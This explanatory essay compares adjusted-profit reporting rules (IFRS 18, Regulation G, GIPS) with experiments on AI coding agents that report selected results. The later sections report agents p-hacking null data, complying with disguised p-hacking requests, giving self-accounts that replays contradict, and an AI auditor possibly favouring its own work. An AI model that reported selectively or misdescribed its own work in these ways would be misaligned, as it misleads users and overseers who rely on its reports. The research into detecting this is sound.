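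Managers decide what to leave out of profit, and almost everything they leave out is an expense or a loss. The average company in Dechow and colleagues' sample excluded five items. A company that can defend leaving out any of five costs has 2^5 = 32 profit figures to choose from, including the standard one. Excluding all five always gives the highest profit, so the company doesn't need to compare the figures.

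### IFRS 18: fixed subtotals and a bridge to them

A new international standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026) reports that the European Union published its adoption in February 2026. Companies must apply the standard retrospectively, so their first accounts under the new rules will show the previous year on the same basis.

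The old standard required a bottom-line profit or loss but no particular subtotals above it. The IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) explains, in its reasons for the change, that companies often used the same label for subtotals with different contents, even within one industry. Under IFRS 18, a company sorts its income and expenses into categories such as operating, investing and financing. It must also show two newly defined subtotals, *operating profit* and *profit before financing and income taxes*.

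Companies may still publish profit measures of their own. IFRS 18 calls these *management-defined performance measures*. BDO's *NZ IFRS 18*, a guide to New Zealand's version, defines one as a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its accounts to convey management's view of the performance of the company as a whole, and that the standards do not already specify. For every such measure, the company must provide in a single note:

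- an explanation of why it reports the measure
- an explanation of how it calculates the measure
- a *reconciliation*, which lists every item that separates the measure from the nearest standard subtotal
- an explanation of any change to the measure

The note must also state that the measures give management's view, according to the version that the AASB, Australia's accounting standards board, has issued.

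The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024), a staff presentation, includes this example of a reconciliation:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating profit, as the standard defines it | 57,000 |
| Add back impairment losses | 6,100 |
| Add back restructuring expenses | 3,800 |
| Take out gains on the sale of property and equipment | −1,800 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 65,100 |

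A reader can check the sum and reverse any adjustment. For example, a reader who considers restructuring an ordinary cost of business can subtract 3,800 and get 61,300. The example also shows where each adjustment appears in the accounts. Of the 6,100 in impairment losses, 1,600 came from research and development expenses and 4,500 from goodwill (the amount a company paid for another business above the value of its identifiable assets). This breakdown prevents the company from hiding a large exclusion in the total, which it could do if it published only the 65,100.

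Companies have usually published adjusted figures outside their accounts, often without any independent check. The new note will be audited, according to the *2024 Corporate Report* (2024) of a company preparing for the Australian version. An auditor can confirm that the company followed its own definition and did the arithmetic correctly, but managers still choose what to exclude, so an audited measure may still be flattering.

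The definition also excludes popular measures such as free cash flow and return on equity, because neither is a subtotal of income and expenses. A company that changes its headline measure from adjusted profit to free cash flow would not have to explain the new figure in the note. Many commenters on the draft standard asked the IASB to cover more measures.

Checking a reconciliation automatically is also harder than the simple arithmetic suggests. Companies attach digital tags to their figures so that software can read them. The IASB staff paper *Management-defined performance measures* (2024) explains that the tagging system's built-in sums could not verify a reconciliation, because each adjustment carries a different kind of tag. The paper recommends changes to make it easier to write separate checking rules, but only some countries that use the IFRS tags have adopted such rules. An overseer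 designing a report template for an AI system can avoid this problem by choosing a format in which software can add up the reconciliation.

### Regulation G and the SEC's guidance

After the corporate scandals of 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, used the act to introduce *Regulation G* in 2003, which covers adjusted profit. The regulation requires a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure to reconcile it to the most directly comparable GAAP measure, and forbids the company from making it misleading through a false statement or an omission.

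Documents that companies file with the SEC must meet stricter conditions, which Black, Christensen and colleagues summarise in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* The company must give the GAAP measure equal or greater prominence and explain why the non-GAAP measure is useful. It may not remove an item as "non-recurring" if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is likely to occur in the next two. It also may not put non-GAAP measures in the GAAP accounts or their notes. IFRS 18, by contrast, brings adjusted measures into the notes so that auditors examine them.

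Deloitte's guide *What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?* reproduces the SEC staff's published views on particular practices.

| What the company does | The SEC staff's view |
|---|---|
| Adjusts for an item this year but not for a similar one last year | Can mislead unless the company discloses and explains the change; if the change is significant, the company may need to recast earlier figures |
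| Excludes one-off charges but keeps one-off gains from the same period | Can mislead |
| Excludes normal, recurring operating expenses | Can mislead; an expense that occurs at irregular intervals still counts as recurring |
| Changes the accounting method, for example by counting revenue when it sends a bill rather than over the life of a subscription | Can mislead |
| Describes every adjustment in detail | The measure can still mislead |

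The second row describes a 2002 enforcement case in which a company told investors that it had removed a "one-time" charge but did not say that it had left one-time gains in. In the staff example above, leaving in the gain of 1,800 would have raised adjusted operating profit from 65,100 to 66,900, and every number in the reconciliation would still have been true.

An excluded cost can also produce a gain later. Suppose a company sets aside $50 million for a lawsuit and excludes the cost from adjusted profit. Two years later it settles for $30 million, and the unused $20 million goes back into standard profit as a gain. If the company doesn't exclude that gain too, its adjusted profit over the whole period is $20 million too high. Deloitte's *Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures* warns companies about this pattern and suggests a formal policy defining their adjustments. Such a policy is effectively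 a commitment, but it binds managers only if someone else can see it and hold them to it.

The SEC staff's view on recurring expenses limits what a company can call exceptional. A chain that regularly opens shops may argue that the cost of each opening is a one-off because it will never open that shop again. The staff reject this argument because opening shops is how such a chain grows. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that installs software updates each month could not exclude every failed update as a one-off event.

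### Changing an exclusion and restating last year

A company may have to change its definitions, and the SEC does not forbid this. Suppose a company has always excluded restructuring costs and gains on property from its adjusted profit, and this year decides to exclude pay in shares as well. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
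| Standard operating profit | 100 | 92 | −8.0% |
| Add back restructuring costs | 10 | 14 | |
| Take out gains on property | −4 | −2 | |
| Adjusted profit, old definition | 106 | 104 | −1.9% |
| Add back pay in shares | 16 | 15 | |
| Adjusted profit, new definition | 122 | 119 | −2.5% |

Last year the company published an adjusted profit of $106 million. If it now publishes $119 million and puts the old figure beside it, adjusted profit appears to have risen by 12%. Each figure is correct under the definition used that year, but the increase comes entirely from the new exclusion. Recalculating last year's figure under the new definition, which is called *restating* it, gives $122 million, so adjusted profit fell by 2.5% on a like-for-like basis.

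Restatement makes the years comparable, but adjusted profit is still higher under the new definition. This year it is 29% above standard operating profit, compared with 13% under the old definition. A reader who values the company at, say, 15 times its adjusted profit would now value it at $225 million more, although the business has not changed. The reconciliation at least shows where the extra $15 million of adjusted profit comes from.

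Restatement does not prevent selective aggregation either. Suppose pay in shares had instead risen from $16 million to $22 million, with standard profit unchanged at $92 million. Adjusted profit would then have risen 3.3% under the new definition, from $122 million to $126 million, but would still have fallen under the old one. A company that sees both results before choosing can adopt the new definition, restate last year's figure correctly and truthfully report growth.

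An *amendment*, meaning a dated change to a commitment with the old version kept, removes this advantage if it takes effect only in the next period. The company would announce now that it will exclude share-based pay starting next year, and report this year's result under the old definition. It could then publish results under both definitions for the first year of the change. The SEC's staff ask for less than this. According to Deloitte, a company should explain what changed, why, and how the new measure helps investors. The company can give this explanation, and recast earlier years, after seeing the results.

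### What the rules changed

Black and colleagues examined whether managers made less aggressive adjustments after Sarbanes-Oxley. They read press releases from 1998 to 2006 and collected 8,136 quarterly results with adjusted earnings, 2,797 from before the law and 5,339 from after it. To identify aggressive adjustments, they compared each company's figure with one based on the exclusions that most analysts following the company accepted. In 21.3% of cases before the law, managers excluded recurring costs beyond those the analysts excluded. The share fell to 17.1% after the law.

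That improvement is modest, and the law may not explain all of it. The economy grew after the recession of 2000–2002, so companies may have had less to hide. Companies also no longer had to amortise goodwill under accounting standards, which left them with less amortisation to exclude. On a second test, the share of companies that met analysts' forecasts only because of their additional exclusions fell from 4.9% to 4.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Managers also became more likely to exclude interest, tax and pay in shares, the last partly because a new standard made companies count such pay as an expense.

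Some companies also reported selectively by leaving a measure out. Black and colleagues cite two studies of companies whose standard profit included a temporary gain. After Regulation G, some of these companies chose not to publish an adjusted figure, which would have been lower. A rule on how to calculate a measure does not stop a company from publishing it only in the quarters when it helps, but a report template with a compulsory field for the measure would.

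The SEC also reviews companies' filings and sends letters questioning what it finds. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, studied how companies responded to these letters between 2004 and 2016. They compared 604 earnings announcements that drew comments on non-GAAP measures with 674 from companies that the SEC reviewed without commenting on such measures, matched by size and, where possible, industry. They measured how each group's next announcements changed.

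Companies that received such comments became slightly more likely to drop non-GAAP earnings. Those that kept them moved them out of headlines, stopped presenting complete non-GAAP income statements and wrote more about why they used them. The amount they excluded did not change significantly, even among companies whose exclusions the SEC had specifically questioned. This difference partly reflects what the SEC asked for. Of the 573 letters that Jo and Yang classified, the SEC objected to the income-statement format in 312 and to the exclusions in 188. Jo and Yang did not check whether the two groups had been changing in similar ways before the letters, and companies may have changed which items they excluded without changing the total. But the results suggest that it is easier to get companies to change how they present a figure than how they calculate it.

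It is hard to judge from the total amount excluded whether the exclusions are reasonable, so Dechow and colleagues rated 24 types of exclusion among S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2017. A loss from a business the company has shut or sold scores 5, because it is unlikely to recur. Interest on debt scores 1, because the company will have to pay it again next year. A company's overall score is the average of its ratings, weighted by the size of each exclusion. A company that excludes $30 million of interest and a $10 million loss from a closed business scores (30 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 40 = 2.0.

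The average score was 2.7, slightly below the neutral value of 3. The median company's exclusions came to about 39% of its GAAP earnings, but Dechow and colleagues used the most aggressive measure that each company published. Of the companies that reported interest expense, 30% excluded it from that measure. Companies with low scores were more likely to beat forecasts only through additional exclusions, and more likely to receive SEC letters. The ratings involve judgement, but academics whom Dechow and colleagues surveyed ranked the exclusions similarly (a correlation of 0.86), while analysts agreed less closely (0.57).

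*A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record, with about 230,000 quarterly results from 2003 to 2023. Adjusted earnings became more common until about 2015 and then levelled off. By 2023, 89% of managers' adjusted figures left out recurring items, up from 68% in 2003. The median amount of these exclusions grew from 6 cents per share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023. Companies also became more profitable over the two decades, which may account for some of this growth.

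Ashby and colleagues then tested whether the excluded costs were as temporary as managers claim. Temporary costs would not help to predict later results. From 2013 to 2023, each dollar of excluded cost was associated with about 64 cents less in operating earnings over the following four quarters, other things being equal. This association was more than twice as strong as in the preceding decade. It weakened after the SEC announced a campaign of letters in 2016, but later returned to nearly its 2016 level.

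In their results, the share of adjusted-earnings cases in which managers published an adjusted figure but analysts did not fell from 13.6% to about 5%. Managers may have become more restrained, or analysts may have become more willing to accept what managers leave out. The evidence for the second explanation is that analysts' own exclusions now also help to predict later results, which they mostly did not do before. If that explanation is right, a test like Black and colleagues', which treats agreement with analysts as a sign of moderation, would miss some of the deterioration. An overseer who judges an AI system's exclusions by what other systems exclude could make the same mistake.

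IFRS 18 is not yet compulsory, so there is no comparable evidence on whether its audited note will work better.

### Which client portfolios enter an average

An investment firm with 40 clients has up to 40 returns to report each year, and would like to show prospective clients the best ones. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, publishes the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which address this by fixing which portfolios count toward the reported average. Compliance is voluntary, but a firm that claims compliance must follow the standards across the whole firm, not just for its successful products.

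The reported average covers a *composite*, a group of portfolios that the firm manages with a similar mandate, objective or strategy. Under the 2020 edition of GIPS, the firm must assign every fee-paying, discretionary client account to at least one composite. Each composite must include all portfolios that meet its definition.

Suppose a firm runs five accounts with the same strategy, and the client with account E leaves at the end of the year. The numbers are invented.

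| Account | Value at start of year ($ million) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12% |
| B | 20 | 9% |
| C | 30 | 7% |
| D | 25 | 4% |
| E | 15 | −2% |

The composite's value-weighted return was 5.8%. The firm might prefer to advertise account A's 12% as "representative" of its strategy, or to average only its current clients' returns, which would give 7.2%. GIPS does not allow the firm to present either figure as the composite's return. A closed account stays in the composite's history up to the last full period in which the firm managed it. Clients tend to leave after poor results, so excluding closed accounts would tend to raise the reported return.

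GIPS also restricts changes to composites. A firm must add new accounts promptly and consistently, so it cannot wait to see how they perform. It may move an account to another composite only if the client's mandate has changed or redefining the composite makes the move appropriate, and the account's past returns stay in the original composite. If the firm redefines a composite or changes its minimum account size, it must not apply the change to earlier years.

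Under GIPS, a new composite definition leaves the old record unchanged, whereas a company that redefines adjusted profit also restates last year's figure. Restatement makes the two years comparable, but the company already knows how the new definition will affect the old data. If an investment firm could redefine its composites retroactively, it could set a minimum account size of $20 million and remove account E from a year that had already ended. The composite's return would rise from 5.8% to 6.5%, even though the change would also remove account A, the best performer. The GIPS rule prevents this but leaves a break in the series when the definition changes. An AI agent's safety record could follow the same rule, with any restated figures shown only alongside the originals.

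Firms still decide how to define their composites, and a firm with many narrow ones is more likely to have at least one that looks good. They also decide when a client's restrictions interfere with a strategy so much that the firm no longer has real discretion over the account, which excludes it from the composite. GIPS requires firms to write down these policies and apply them consistently, but only recommends independent verification.

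### Ban the chosen measure, or allow it with a bridge

GIPS does not let a firm replace the composite with its own selection. Regulation G and IFRS 18 let a company publish its own measure beside a standard one if it shows how to get from one to the other. According to *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*, the IASB considered keeping such measures out of the profit statement, where they might mislead or gain undue prominence.

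A ban suits cases where people can agree beforehand on what belongs in the figure. An investment firm has a list of its clients, and few people would defend an average that omits those whose investments did badly. Agreement is harder for profit, because standard profit mixes lasting income with one-off events, and adjusted profit often predicts later results better. In Ashby and colleagues' data for the last decade, a dollar of adjusted earnings was 4.4 to 9.4 times as informative about later results as a dollar of exclusions. Dechow and colleagues cite a study by Gomez, Heflin and Wang in which analysts' forecasts became less accurate after companies stopped publishing non-GAAP income statements. A complete ban would therefore deprive investors of useful information.

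American companies have had to publish reconciliations since 2003, but their recurring exclusions have still grown. A reconciliation lets a careful reader undo an adjustment but gives managers little reason not to make it. The SEC therefore requires a reconciliation for every adjusted measure and also objects to some exclusions, however fully the company explains them.

In the weekly report on unauthorised actions, a manager could let the agent add its own figure. The agent might subtract 41 actions that had no lasting effect from this week's 63 unauthorised actions and report 22. The manager could then inspect the 41. But the rule for suspending the agent's access should still use the original rate, because a bridge protects the overseer only if the overseer acts on the fixed figure. Company boards may not always do so. Jo and Yang cite research by Guest, Kothari and Pozen, who found that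 chief executives tend to receive excessive pay where adjusted earnings are far above GAAP earnings. This suggests that the adjusted figure influences the directors who set their pay.

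## AI coding agents asked to find a result

Trial investigators and company managers have a financial or reputational stake in a good result. An AI system that analyses someone else's data has no such stake, so only experiments can show whether it reports results selectively. Most of these experiments use *coding agents*, which are language models that can open files, write and run programs, and revise them after seeing the output. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

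*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from their integrity, which fails when something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still report results selectively. It may do so because the user wants a striking result or has given it an opinion to defend, or without any encouragement.

### A programme that did nothing

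Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers gave the data to four coding agents, two from Anthropic (Claude) and two from OpenAI (GPT), and told each that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agents could choose the outcome, the time point, which participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

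| Agent | Datasets in which it reported p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An agent that had chosen one analysis in advance would have reported a significant result about 5% of the time. Nine outcomes at two time points give 18 comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets, so an agent could reach Opus's rate by running each comparison once and reporting the best. Reaching Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna must also have varied the participants or the statistical model.

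The individual analyses were sound. The researchers took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on fresh data with no effect. Only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The false findings came from choosing among valid tests after seeing their results.

The researchers also used data from three published economics studies, in case simulated data made the agent behave oddly. They shuffled or invented the treatment so that it could have had no effect. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets. All three studies had pre-registered plans, but the researchers withheld these from the agent because a plan would have hindered the selection they wanted to observe. They did not test how much difference the plans would have made.

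The request for a compelling finding invited selection, although the same prompt told the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. Agents sometimes refuse a blunter request. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents would p-hack, which means trying analyses until one is significant. They ran 640 sessions, using eight prompts and four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the same request was worded as a respectable-sounding statistical exercise. A user who words a request that way, even innocently, may therefore get a selected result without warning.

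### Replaying the agent

A reader who sees one significant result cannot tell whether the analyst would have reported the same analysis if it had come out differently. Nobody can wipe a human analyst's memory and ask again with other data, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as one likes. Gunsilius and colleagues built a test on this:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with its p-value and the program that calculates it.
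2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run that program on each. They set apart the favourable subsamples, in which the p-value is no higher than the one the agent reported.
3. They give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt. Each copy does its own analysis and describes it before seeing the original, then judges whether the two match. They match if they use the same statistical model, including the outcome and population, and test the same null hypothesis.
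4. The researchers compare how often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples and on the others.

The *selection multiplier*, λ, measures how much the results influenced the agent's choice of analysis. It is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least as favourable as the original, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. If the results had no influence, the two probabilities should be about equal, so λ should be close to 1. Multiplying the reported p-value by λ gives the corrected p-value.

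Suppose an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the agent reports half of its analyses on average. It reports an average of 97.5% of those with p ≤ 0.05. Selective reporting therefore multiplies the false-positive rate among reported analyses by 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, raising it from 5% to 9.75%.

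In practice, the researchers estimate two rates from the replays. Let a be the rate at which copies choose the original analysis on favourable subsamples, and b the rate on the rest. Under the null hypothesis, a fraction p of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate is p·a + (1 − p)·b, and

corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

In the simulated trials, Luna's copies chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. The share of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1% with the correction and an allowance for the limited number of replays. In the three real datasets, it fell from 97% to 5.9%.

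The correction also misses some true effects. The researchers ran further simulations in which the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. A test of that outcome, specified in advance, detected the effect in 79% of datasets, compared with 49% for the corrected result. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of specifying the outcome in advance, because the pre-specified test measured the outcome that had changed, and a researcher who had committed to testing debt or distress instead would have missed the effect.

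The method needs hundreds or thousands of replays, and assumes that the agent describes its own analyses accurately and selects in a similar way on small and large datasets. It also needs at least one copy of the agent to choose the original analysis again. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, no copy did, so the researchers could not estimate a correction.

### Minimum wages and immigration

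Gunsilius and colleagues then gave Luna the data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses it could justify. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and the study compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants there with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. In a second task, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank wanted a compelling finding on immigration and public support for welfare from surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries.

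| | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's reported p-value | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Same analysis chosen on favourable subsamples | 143 of 1,135 (12.6%) | 79 of 500 (15.8%) |
| Same analysis chosen on other subsamples | 133 of 1,850 (7.2%) | 32 of 500 (6.4%) |
| Selection multiplier | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.043 | 0.030 |

Luna selected results in both cases, though far less than in the simulated trials. Both corrected p-values are still below 0.05, so a selected result may well be true. The minimum-wage result is borderline, because the number of replays was limited and the corrected value could be as high as 0.052.

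In the minimum-wage task, the choice of what to count as employment strongly affected significance. Agents could count all employees, only full-time ones, or full-time equivalents (which treat part-timers as fractions of a full-time worker) with or without managers. They chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. They also defaulted to full-time equivalents without managers, using that measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. Two AI reviewers eventually judged 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. A reviewer who checks only whether a metric is defensible would miss this kind of selection.

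The immigration task shows why an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare and reported the result for government responsibility for the unemployed, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Support for that responsibility was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher. This result was unfavourable for a pro-immigration think tank, but all six estimates were negative. After the first regression, Luna had said that it was trying the other questions to check breadth and that they would not drive its choice of model. The replays indicate that the results did affect which analysis it reported.

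Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not report selectively in the minimum-wage task. Its multiplier was almost exactly 1, while two stronger GPT models had multipliers of 1.79 and 1.98. In one run Sonnet wrote that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have followed an analysis it had memorised, but its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so an overseer cannot assume that a model will behave the same way on one task as on another.

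### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being told to. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.02. The Holm correction refines this method but treats the smallest p-value the same way. Both limit the chance of any false positive in a family of tests, if someone fixed the family before seeing the data.

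When a coding agent corrects for multiple testing, it counts the tests it ran, but the data influenced which tests it chose. An agent that finds a strong result on its third attempt may stop and correct for three tests, even though it would have tried thirty on different data. The correction should cover every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset, including those it didn't run on this one.

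GPT-6.1-Sol's run on the minimum-wage data had this problem. The count was 26 analyses, and the Holm correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Yet the count ranged from 6 to 194 in replays on subsamples, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs on the full data with shuffled treatments. Correcting for 12 analyses would raise a p-value of 0.001 to 0.012, while correcting for 1,252 would raise it to the maximum of 1. Between 25% and 36% of Sol's replays also chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays chose 129 different analyses in all, and correcting for even 38 of them would raise 0.027 to 1. The list of 26 was therefore too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it already made the result non-significant. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053 because it corrected only for how much Sol's choice of analysis depended on the results.

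The agents also applied their corrections unevenly. In the simulated trials without effects, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three corrected nearly all of theirs, typically for more than 300 tests. No agent gave the corrected value as its headline p-value, and the corrected value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. Someone who read only the opening would often have seen a false finding without a concrete reason to doubt it.

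Fixing the metric definitions in advance deals with both problems. If the manager in the weekly-report example lists the 72 permitted summaries before the week begins, a Bonferroni correction for all 72 is valid whichever summary the agent puts first. A report template can then require the corrected value in the headline.

### Agents with an assigned opinion

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on four language models run 4,946 analyses on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. (When 29 human teams analysed the red-card data, 20 found significant evidence of bias.) Each agent had to state whether the data supported a hypothesis. The prompt called the hypothesis plausible, called it implausible, described it neutrally, told the agent to look for analyses that supported it, or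 openly encouraged p-hacking.

The share of agents finding support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the question, when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Most of this difference came from instructions to search for support, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. So the agents' behaviour reflected the instructions they were given more than any preference for one side.

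The researchers had decided in advance which quantity the agents should estimate. For the referees, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin, after adjustment for other factors. But the agents still chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for and how to calculate uncertainty, and these choices were enough to produce opposite conclusions. The REEACT trial's register entry named an outcome but left the same kind of gap.

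An AI auditor read the full log of each run and rejected those with invented results or clear errors of method. It passed 67% of all runs, but fewer than half of those in which the prompt asked for confirmation. This removed some of the prompts' effect, but they still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models tested. Its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. They may have been the most careful, or it may have been lenient towards work like its own.

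Another experiment used the immigration data and gave agents personas for or against immigration. The agents often reached conclusions that matched their personas. An AI reviewer approved 86% of their analyses, and 78% were approved by most of the human experts who reviewed them. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

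The newer models appear harder to steer with an assigned opinion, though the groups were small and covered a single topic. Resistance to a persona does not guarantee neutral reporting. Luna ignored its persona here but reported a false finding in nearly every simulated trial, so an overseer who tested only for political bias would have passed it.

### Selection that nobody requested

Evidence that agents report selectively without encouragement is weaker. Ciprian's *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results* describes an experiment by Gao and Xiao in which 150 agents received identical data, hypotheses and instructions. Their results differed substantially because they made different reasonable choices, including which measure to use. These differences do not show that any agent preferred a favourable answer, but a user could still select one by running the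 agent several times and keeping only one report.

An open-ended question can also lead an agent to report selectively. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, asked Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran all pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Even ten variables would have 45 pairs, so chance could easily produce a p-value that low. Looking for interesting patterns in noisy data is much the same as looking for significant ones, even though Kucharski had not asked for significance.

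*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further, stating that AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. In one of the two studies it cites, by Asher and colleagues, agents refused an open request to p-hack but complied with a disguised one. This is evidence of how easily a user can prompt selective reporting, but it does not establish how often agents do it unprompted.

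All of these were research tasks, in which no agent summarised a log of its own actions for a manager who might restrict its access. A manager requesting a routine monitoring report does not ask for a compelling finding, which should reduce selection. But an agent reporting on itself may have a reason to prefer good news, and can more easily report it if it also writes its own decision rules. The rates of 54% to 98% therefore cannot serve as estimates for monitoring reports.

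The replay test would also need adapting because it assumes independent units, such as trial participants. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series, where one observation affects the next, and an agent's log is a time series, since one failed action often leads to another. A manager could still apply the basic idea by writing several artificial logs and giving each to a fresh copy of the agent with the usual request. In some logs, the overall rate of unauthorised actions would fall while the rates for routine and privileged actions rose, and in others the reverse would happen. If the copies consistently led with whichever figure had improved, the manager would know that the agent was choosing its metric based on the result.

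## AI agents that write their own decision rules

After running its regressions, an agent still has to decide whether the results support the hypothesis. If immigration has a significant effect on answers to two of six survey questions, two analysts who agree on every number may still disagree about this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied how coding agents make this decision and what happens when the user wants a particular answer.

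Two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), received survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Earlier research had found no general effect, and only 8 of 72 human teams had declared support for the hypothesis.

In each run, the agent first wrote a plan of at most 750 words without running any analysis. It then carried out the plan and chose one of three verdicts: "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". Each agent did this 20 times under each of three prompts, with no memory of earlier runs and no human help.

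### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues separate two layers of an analysis. The *design layer* covers the choices that produce the estimates, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical model to use. The *verdict layer* covers the rule that turns those estimates into a conclusion, and whether the written conclusion follows that rule. One such rule is to declare support if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant negative effect.

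They argue that variety is useful in the design layer, because many different analyses show how far a result depends on any one choice. Without a fixed verdict rule, however, the same variety lets the analyst choose among conclusions. Human analysts also have some freedom in how they draw conclusions from their results. Across the 73 teams, the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

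With the neutral prompt, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, one for each pairing of an outcome with a measure of immigration. Its runs produced 53 on average, or 2.6 times as many. Codex planned 19 and produced 18 on average, though single runs ranged from 2 to 58. The human teams produced about 1.8 times as many models as they had planned.

Alizadeh and colleagues write that every Claude Code run exceeded its plan. That cannot be strictly true, because the smallest run had 14 models and every plan implied at least 14. Their count of planned models also leaves out any robustness checks listed in a plan, so the agent had planned some of the excess. Even so, about 19% of Claude Code's estimates were negative and significant, or roughly ten per run. A report on an average run could therefore cite that many significant results in favour of the hypothesis, although most of the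 run's estimates showed no clear effect.

### From 2 verdicts of "support" to 18

One of the other prompts told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
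| Runs concluding "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

(Alizadeh and colleagues give Claude Code's neutral count of rules as 11 in one place and 12 in another.)

Claude Code's estimates moved slightly in the requested direction. The confidence intervals overlap, though a modest real shift is possible. The share of significant estimates rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 80 points for verdicts. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had little effect.

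Codex's verdicts changed no more than chance could explain, but its share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of models, but an agent looking for negative effects might also drop models that gave positive ones.

The remaining prompt told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, without asking them to select anything. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, again within the range of chance.

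Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's 18 verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. In its neutral runs, none of the 11 plans with a rule led to a verdict of "support", but 2 of the 9 without one did. Under the instruction, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those led to the same verdict.

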